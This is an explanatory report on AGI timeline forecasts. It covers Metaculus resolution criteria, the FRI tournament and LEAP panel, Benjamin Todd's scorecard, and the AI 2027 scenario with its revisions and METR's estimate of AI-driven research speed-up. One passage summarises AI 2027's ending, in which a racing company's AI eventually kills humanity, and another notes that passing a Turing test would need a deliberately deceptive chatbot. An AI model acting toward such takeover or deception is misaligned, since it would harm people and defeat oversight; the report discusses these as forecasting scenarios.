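For both questions a single system has to pass every test. A bundle of separate programs doesn't count.

| Question | Test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | A text-only Turing test like the one for the Loebner Prize's silver award | Unsettled |
| Weakly general | 90% on Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to | Score reached |
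| Weakly general | A 75th-percentile score on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Score reached in 2023 |
| Weakly general | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Not credited to a system that passes the other tests |
| General | A two-hour Turing test with judges who try to catch the machine out | Unsettled |
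| General | Assembling a complex model car from written instructions | Not credited |
| General | An average of 90% on a broad set of exam questions, and at least 75% in every subject | Average reached |
| General | 90% at the first attempt on interview-level programming problems | Probably within reach |

Several of these tests could delay the date for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Companies would earn little by teaching a chatbot to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 video game. One trader bet "no" on Manifold's play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of that game and the single-system rule. The SAT test also requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which outsiders can hardly check for a model trained on much of the internet. A system that did every desk job perfectly would still not count as general AI if it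 couldn't build the car.

The Turing tests may be the main obstacle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this test is the hardest of the weakly general criteria because it is the only adversarial one. A judge can look for whatever the machine does worst, while an exam has fixed questions. Developers also train their chatbots to admit to being AI, so a company would have to deliberately build a deceptive version.

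Other rules could bring the date forward. According to the copy of the text on Manifold's *When will the first general AI system*, the general AI question can be settled by a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could pass, or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts. A company eager to announce AGI might therefore settle the question without demonstrating its system. The tests also leave out long projects, original research and learning a new job, so a system could pass all four and still be a poor employee. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the system that settled the question would not deserve the name AGI, but only seven people traded and the market's creator judges the outcome.

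These problems are common enough that Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* of prediction sites "gaming resolution criteria". A Metaculus median is best read as a forecast of when someone will both pass these particular tests and prove it.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and finally joined mixed teams before giving their last forecasts.

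The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to pay forecasters for accuracy, but it couldn't wait until 2100 to score their answers. For the long-range questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other good forecasters will answer. This works if the best way to predict a careful group's answer is to work out the truth, but it could also reward people for guessing the fashionable view.

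The tournament's "advanced AI" had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. Participants also estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

| Group | Advanced AI (5% and 95% dates) | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
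| Superforecasters | 2060 (2035, 2120) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 2046 (2029, 2097) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 2046 (2029, 2100) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI, and only five answered the question about Bostrom. The 32 to 34 superforecasters are a better sample, but their date is hard to reconcile with Metaculus forecasts. Hadshar judges advanced AI to be harder than Metaculus' "weakly general AI" but easier than its "general AI", because advanced AI needs no robotics. Metaculus users would therefore presumably have dated advanced AI between 2028 and 2040, at least 20 years before the superforecasters did, so the difference in definitions can't explain the gap. Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, also expected AGI much sooner than the superforecasters did. In January 2023 it gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030.

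The superforecasters' answers weren't consistent either. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a median chance of 13% that AGI would arrive by 2070, although the same people had given 2060 as the date by which advanced AI was 50% likely. The survey's definition of AGI, cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something equally profound, may explain the difference. But they also put the chance of world output growing by more than 15% in a single year at 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. An event can't become less likely when it has 30 more years to happen, so at least some of them must have contradicted themselves.

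Over months of argument, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while the AI experts' rose by 35%. On the Bostrom question, the experts' spread roughly tripled, though with only five people, one person changing their answer could cause that. The two groups still finished 14 years apart on advanced AI, and Hadshar reports that they disagreed more about AI than about the tournament's other subjects.

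The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* has since scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
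| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off every time. They were too optimistic about some other technologies. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, but the actual price was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

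The computing forecasts were worse. Superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to use $35 million of computation. Hadshar found that developers had already passed this figure in 2023. Hardware prices were also outside the superforecasters' 90% range by then. Some participants used old data and unknowingly forecast that computing would cost more in the future than it already did. Many others multiplied a figure for current spending by a modest factor. The experts' forecasts for spending in 2030 started well above the superforecasters' and came down after the discussion, so here persuasion probably made the experts less accurate.

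Earlier contests had similar results for benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that professional forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021, and again in his follow-up for 2023. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament also underestimated benchmark progress, but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Forecasters who underestimate benchmark progress therefore don't necessarily underestimate everything else connected with AI.

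Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than simply extrapolating the current trend. FRI also found almost no correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. It did not run the same test on beliefs about AGI dates, but selecting the most accurate participants may not reveal the right date.

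Alexander reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly this skill decays on unusual ones. When AGI will arrive is a very unusual question, so it is unclear how well AI forecasters can answer it.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so it could not record how participants reacted to the release. In June 2025 FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month and is due to run through 2028. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, far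 longer than people spend on most opinion polls.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when AGI will arrive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, and the superforecasters' median date is 2047.

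The headline date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. For an expert with those numbers, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). That happens about halfway between 2050 and 2065, so her unconditional median would be around 2057. This figure is rough because the published numbers are medians of separate answers.

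Superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts on every question. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. On a ten-level scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, their average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, about twice the rise among experts. These averages include only people who took both surveys, so turnover can't explain the change, as it could for the LessWrong figures. However, about three quarters of these respondents stayed within one level of their first answer.

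### The question about other people's answers

LEAP's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, and FRI published these figures as the chances of those scenarios.

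*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, first objected to the survey's scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do roughly half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load dishwashers. Someone who expected AI to stall had no better option and might have taken the slow scenario as a reasonable minimum. An author of the FRI report replied that the phrase "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and agreed that FRI should have included that phrase when reporting the results. The author also said that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

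A later edit to the post raised a more basic problem, that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose one panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks the whole panel will judge the outcome correctly. She expects 23% of the panel, on average, to choose "rapid", but if she gave the single most likely result instead, she would answer 0%. Another panellist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of his colleagues to mistake it for rapid. He also answers 23%, although his own probability of rapid progress is zero. Readers can't tell from the published figures which kind of reasoning produced an answer.

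The FRI author defended the method with the arguments used for reciprocal scoring. It lets the organisers reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer, and a well-chosen crowd's judgement is often good. Those are reasonable grounds for asking the question, but they don't make the answers probabilities. By 2 December FRI had corrected its forum announcement and changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The post credits the blogger titotal with persuading FRI.

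The 2026 AGI question avoids this ambiguity, because panellists gave a probability that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI had arrived. It is still a forecast of opinion, since the answer would be no if AGI arrived and most panellists denied it.

### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who had joined LEAP in August 2025, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with events.

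| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most panellists: about 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
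| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most panellists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than those of most panellists, but AI still easily exceeded them. He blames two mistakes. First, after AI progress sped up in 2024, he often set his forecasts halfway between the old and new trends in case the faster pace didn't last. Second, he misjudged how scores grow. On a steady exponential trend, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so small early gains can come just before large ones.

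The time-horizon miss looks worst in the details of the Forecasting Research Institute survey. Panellists answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the published record was an hour and a half, and the groups' medians for the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, roughly what the panel had expected after eight more months of progress. (Todd's date of April is slightly earlier than METR's announcement.)

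LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. Their median forecast was a 60% chance by 2040, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came about a year after they answered. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 were further off, having expected to wait until about 2054.

But the forecasters were right to expect little visible effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that there has been none. They predicted how slowly the economy would respond better than how quickly the models would improve, which suggests that most of them didn't underrate everything about AI. This difference matters for anyone forecasting transformative AI rather than AGI.

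Todd's scorecard probably exaggerates how much the forecasts underestimated progress. He graded his own work and chose which questions to include. He had also argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so faster progress supports his case. Much of the list is benchmarks, where forecasters have most often underestimated progress. He does report his failures, including his low odds on a Millennium problem.

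The timing adds another bias. By October, a forecast for the end of 2026 could already have proved too low, but not too high, because AI still had two months to catch up. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high, as he concedes, but it couldn't yet count as a miss when he wrote.

Respondents to a separate survey did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared their forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was 20 percentage points, on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Todd, forecasting months later, predicted a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than these respondents had for the end of 2025.

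## The AI 2027 scenario and its revised dates

In 2018 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, reportedly had a median date of about 2070 for AGI. By the summer of 2024 he expected an intelligence explosion in 2027, in which AI would improve AI at an ever faster rate. He then moved his forecast to about 2030, and in November 2026 he returned it to 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, have published a reason for nearly every recent change, including the ones they later reversed. Such explanations are rare in forecasts from panels and surveys.

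### The 2021 essay

Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 Looks Like* on LessWrong in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT came out. The essay describes the future one year at a time and stops in 2026, before AGI arrives.

| Year in the essay | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn large models into entertaining but erratic chatbots | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 |
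| 2023 | The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train | OpenAI's chief executive said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips with export controls | The US restricted chip sales to China from October 2022 |
| 2024 | Enthusiasm fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled in a year, to 300 million |
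| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as experts | Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022 |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious, profitable work | Coding agents were earning billions of dollars a year |

On the last point, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. The essay's political predictions were less accurate. Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda and censorship to help split the internet into separate ideological territories, but one of his later co-authors has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared.

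Most of the successful predictions extended trends that were already visible in 2021, such as larger models and larger budgets. Few people extended those trends as accurately, but this is only weak evidence that Kokotajlo can predict when a trend will break. He made a similar point when he called his next scenario more speculative than the essay because it describes about two years of ordinary progress and then an intelligence explosion.

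### A storyline and its authors' medians

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published on 3 April 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses each generation of its AI to build the next. Its models automate much of its programming in 2026 and all of it by early 2027. Later that year they surpass its human researchers, and by the end of the year they are superintelligent. China steals one of the models and races to catch up. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing and its AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and builds an AI it can control, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

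*AI 2027* takes its title from the team's single most likely year. Their medians were later, though many readers took the title as their forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept the story in 2027 because he still thought that year the most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other team members' medians were in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean about a one-in-five chance of things moving faster.

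The most likely year can come before the median because delays have no upper limit. A forecaster might consider 2027 the most likely single year and still put more than half of the probability on 2028 or later.

AI 2027 may also be too fast because of how it was written. Its authors wrote one period, then the period that seemed likely to follow, until they reached the end, then scrapped the draft and started again. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that a chain of most likely steps is usually shorter than the most likely total. Suppose AGI requires four stages in a row, each of which most likely takes six months but averages a year because it sometimes takes much longer. A story built from the most likely steps would take two years. If the lengths are independent and follow the gamma distribution that AI Impacts used for its surveys, the most likely total is three and a half years.

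### From time horizons to automated research

The forecasters extend the trend in METR's time horizons to a length at which they think AI could take over programming. They then estimate how much this would speed up research, and how soon the faster research would reach the next milestone.

The group now calls the programming milestone Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), is roughly the point at which the company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is what the group usually means by AGI, beats the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

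If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the wait for the coding milestone is

wait = *D* × log₂(*H*\* / *H*)

where *D* is the doubling time, *H* is the current horizon and *H*\* is the horizon the forecaster thinks is needed. In April 2026 the longest published horizon at 80% success was about an hour and a half. Kokotajlo had been using a threshold of three years of human work, or about 6,000 hours, which was 12 doublings away. At his earlier doubling time of 5.5 months, that would take five and a half years. He then shortened the doubling time to four months, which cuts the wait to four years, and lowered the threshold to one year of work, which cuts it to about three and a half. The date comes out in late 2029.

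His actual median was mid-2028. The trend can also steepen in the group's models, partly because AI speeds up its own development. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as in some runs of the 2025 model, the same calculation shows the trend reaching the threshold after about 27 months, in mid-2028.

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but its revised measurements in January 2026 gave a doubling time of 4.3 months for the period since 2023. Two horizons reported by Understanding AI provide a rougher check. They rose from four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or a doubling every 4.7 months.

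For the stages after coding is automated, the group's newer model adds research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Faster programming alone is of limited help if humans still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results. AI with better taste makes more progress with the same computers, and the model uses this effect to estimate the time from Automated Coder to SAR and beyond.

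### Objections to the curve

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the original model, aimed mainly at the steepening curve. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first one. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting length. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and little on what AI can do today. In the example above, an AI that could manage only one-second tasks in April 2026 would reach year-long tasks ten months later than one that could already manage tasks of an hour and a half.

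The group's main defence is that the curve has to steepen eventually. Someone who can complete a two-year project doesn't need many new skills for a four-year one, and an AI that could do everything people do would have no finite limit on the length of task it could handle. This is a good reason to expect faster doublings at some point, but it doesn't show that they have begun or that 10% is the right figure. Fithian's finding that some early doublings were unusually easy suggests that later ones could be harder.

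Past data don't settle the question. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But a single new technique could have sped up progress once without causing it to keep accelerating. The time-horizon data also come largely from programming tasks, on which AI companies have worked especially hard to improve their models.

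titotal also found that a widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model. The group conceded that the graph contained an error, and the error affects how the forecast looks in hindsight. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, calculate that horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph.

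By August 2026 the group had largely accepted that time horizons were a poor basis for forecasting the coding milestone. Nobody knew what horizon the milestone required, or whether any finite one would be enough, and small disagreements about the steepening led to very different dates. The group gave more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift at Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The uplift needed for the milestone is clearer than the horizon needed, but uplift is much harder to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April, while a METR study had found only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because AI enthusiasts had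 been less willing to take part.

### Later, then earlier

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion: 2027 | — |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion: 2028 | Superhuman coder: 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder: late 2029 | Automated Coder: early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 | Automated Coder: mid-2030 |
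| August 2026 | SAR: end of 2028 | — |
| November 2026 | SAR: 2027 | SAR: 2027 |

The forecast events differ, so the table shows the direction of each change better than its size. For example, a superhuman coder is a somewhat stronger system than an Automated Coder.

In December 2025 the group replaced its model with one that predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later. The main reason was the new model's assumption that AI would speed up research less before it had fully automated coding. The forecasters' own dates moved by less, because they had never fully trusted the old model. Lifland had forecast a superhuman coder in 2030 when the old model gave December 2028, to allow for errors in the model and unforeseen obstacles.

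By April 2026, however, both men had moved their forecasts for Automated Coder and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, because METR had revised its measurements and new models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The group gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that AI would soon automate their work, though many other researchers disagreed.

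In August the dates moved only slightly. Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue all gave nearly the same date for Automated Coder, which made him somewhat more confident. But he and his colleagues had chosen the inputs for all three methods, so an error in their overall view could have affected all three.

Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected SAR to arrive in 2027. Their individual estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Since August, the group's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so these dates would not apply if companies or governments deliberately slowed it.

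### METR's estimate of the speed-up

The largest reason for November's change was an investigation of Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal test results, computing, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team used an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 the rate rose to about 29. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the ratio of the new rate to the old as 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

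That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Different assumptions about how hard the tests are give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the tests have clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. The case for a lasting change depends on models that outsiders cannot test.

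METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, with other causes more important at the start. Readers can't check this reasoning because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this removal and adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

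Lifland and colleagues converted the estimate into a figure for their model. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress 1.7 times as fast. In the August model, the chance of a figure that high by November had been less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group.

The August inputs show why it seemed so unlikely. With an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, Kokotajlo's engineers would be only about 2.5 times as fast by November. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of progress takes far more than that. (Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the investigation.) If training computation keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double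 the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

Improving algorithms in turn takes both researchers and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computers stay the same, doubling the rate of improvement takes four times the research labour, and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough final estimate is a tenfold speed-up of Anthropic's researchers. She notes that the company's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

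Kokotajlo had known of such reports in August but discounted them because employees might overrate their own tools. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold uplift in April. If that uplift had doubled every 3.5 months, the group's corrected estimate from the surveys, it would have reached about elevenfold by October. The discount therefore explains much of the surprise. It is less certain that the discount was a mistake, because Cotra's tenfold figure is an inference from METR's estimate, and both could be too high. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to the model's inputs and structure but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

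They used several methods to get from this estimate to a date for SAR:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the model runs in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |

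The earliest date is the least convincing. It relies only on the runs that match METR's estimate, a small and unusual set from a model that had just failed. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. The other methods are simpler and don't allow for AI speeding up research further, so their dates could be too late. But all four methods depend heavily on figures from one company, so their rough agreement is weaker support than agreement between four independent measurements would be.

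Mowshowitz was less surprised by METR's findings than most, but he still thought the group had gone too far. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) he put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but said that, unless there was a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

### Evidence against a large speed-up

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that Anthropic has sped up but gives AI less of the credit. He starts from a formula in which progress in software is proportional to

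labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

With fixed computation, doubling progress would take about 3.5 times the labour. But a company whose researchers start producing more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more computers for testing. If it doubles both labour and computers, progress also doubles, and the extra computers account for 45% of the gain. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of Anthropic's speed-up is below half. METR's finding about *training* computation doesn't settle this, because the computers used to test ideas are a separate input.

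The objection matters more for the next year than for the last one, because a company can move computers from other uses into research only until none are left to move. If much of the speed-up came from this shift, extending the trend through 2027 would require adding new hardware as fast as existing computers were moved.

Google's experience also differs from Anthropic's. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on a new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI was automating some parts of the work, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's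 *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could help in this way without causing the measurable acceleration that Google looked for in its October report.

The November forecast could still be right despite Google's finding, because it requires only one company to build SAR. But the finding makes the general explanation less secure. If AI that can write most of a company's code were enough to double the pace of research, Google should have seen some of the effect. Anthropic may have better models for this work or use them more effectively, or METR's estimate may be too high.

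### The scenario's pace

The group has also compared the 2025 scenario with actual events. It gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 100% means events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 50% means they moved half as fast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%. By July, with more data, the figure was about 75%.

The result depends on how the predictions are grouped. Averaging within categories first gave 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Results for individual predictions varied even more. AI 2027 predicted that the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025,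 four months later than predicted.

An earlier outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and described the scenario as only a month behind. But the scenario was then less than six months old, so a one-month delay already meant progress was at roughly 80% of the predicted pace. The August predictions were also the easiest in the scenario. A later prediction, that China would consolidate its AI companies into a national effort in mid-2026, apparently did not come true.

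At 65% of the scenario's pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking up 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to be growing more slowly by then, so they shifted the period to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

A single figure for overall pace also hides how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure that matters most for those dates. In February this measure was among the furthest behind the scenario, and one critic calculated from the group's own figures that the speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. In November, the group used METR's estimate and put the same kind of speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Part of the reversal may be a real jump in 2026, but some of it probably comes from the change in measurement, because the February figure came from the group's own guesses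 and the November figure from a test index at one company.

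## Why the dates moved earlier after 2020

Forecasters moved their dates earlier mainly because AI kept succeeding at tasks that people with later dates had thought would require another breakthrough. But the dates fluctuated more than AI progress did. Many forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, even though AI improved faster than its long-run average that year, and then moved them earlier again in 2026. New respondents, easier definitions of AGI, forecasters copying one another and commercial interests could also have shifted the published dates, and the data can rule out only some of these explanations.

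### Larger models

Around 2010, people with late dates often assumed that AGI had to wait for new ideas. Most participants in the AGI-09 poll doubted that much more money would help. GPT-3 was evidence against this view. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, credits it with following instructions to some extent and with rudimentary reasoning after seeing a few examples. OpenAI produced these skills by training a much larger version of its previous model, GPT-2, rather than by programming each one. Researchers had also found scaling laws, regular relationships in which a model predicts text better as developers add parameters, data and computing power. If those relationships held, developers could make much of the remaining progress by spending more money.

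People drew this conclusion at different times. Metaculus users had moved much earlier by October 2022, while the AI researchers surveyed that summer had hardly moved. Cotra moved her median ten years earlier in 2022, but new models were not her main reason. A reader of Astral Codex Ten quotes her as saying that the change came largely from "thinking about things more and talking about them with people".

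ChatGPT and GPT-4 seem to have persuaded many of the remaining researchers to move their dates earlier. Until then, many people assumed that a program trained on text could sound fluent without understanding much. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said no text could teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 got it right within about a year. It also did well on a bar exam and was useful to programmers. The researchers' combined date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier.

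ChatGPT was a smaller technical advance than its effect on forecasts suggests. OpenAI had trained an existing kind of model to follow instructions and be helpful. According to the careers charity 80,000 Hours (2026), this training carried over surprisingly well to almost everything users asked for. Some researchers may have been seeing for the first time what existing methods could do.

### Reasoning models

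By 2024, training ever larger models on more text was bringing smaller gains, and this kind of scaling seemed to be running out. OpenAI's o1, released that September, improved in another way, through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model writes out many attempts at a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way also generate much more reasoning before they answer.

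In December 2024, OpenAI showed results from a successor, o3, which Wildeford recalls were well beyond what people had anticipated. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put AGI three to five years away.

Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen two to three times as fast since reasoning models arrived, though other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration. An earlier estimate dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1, so reasoning models may not be the whole explanation.

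### The reversal of 2025

The Metaculus median for general AI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 by January 2026. 80,000 Hours gives several technical reasons for the change in mood, most of which concern the limits of reasoning models.

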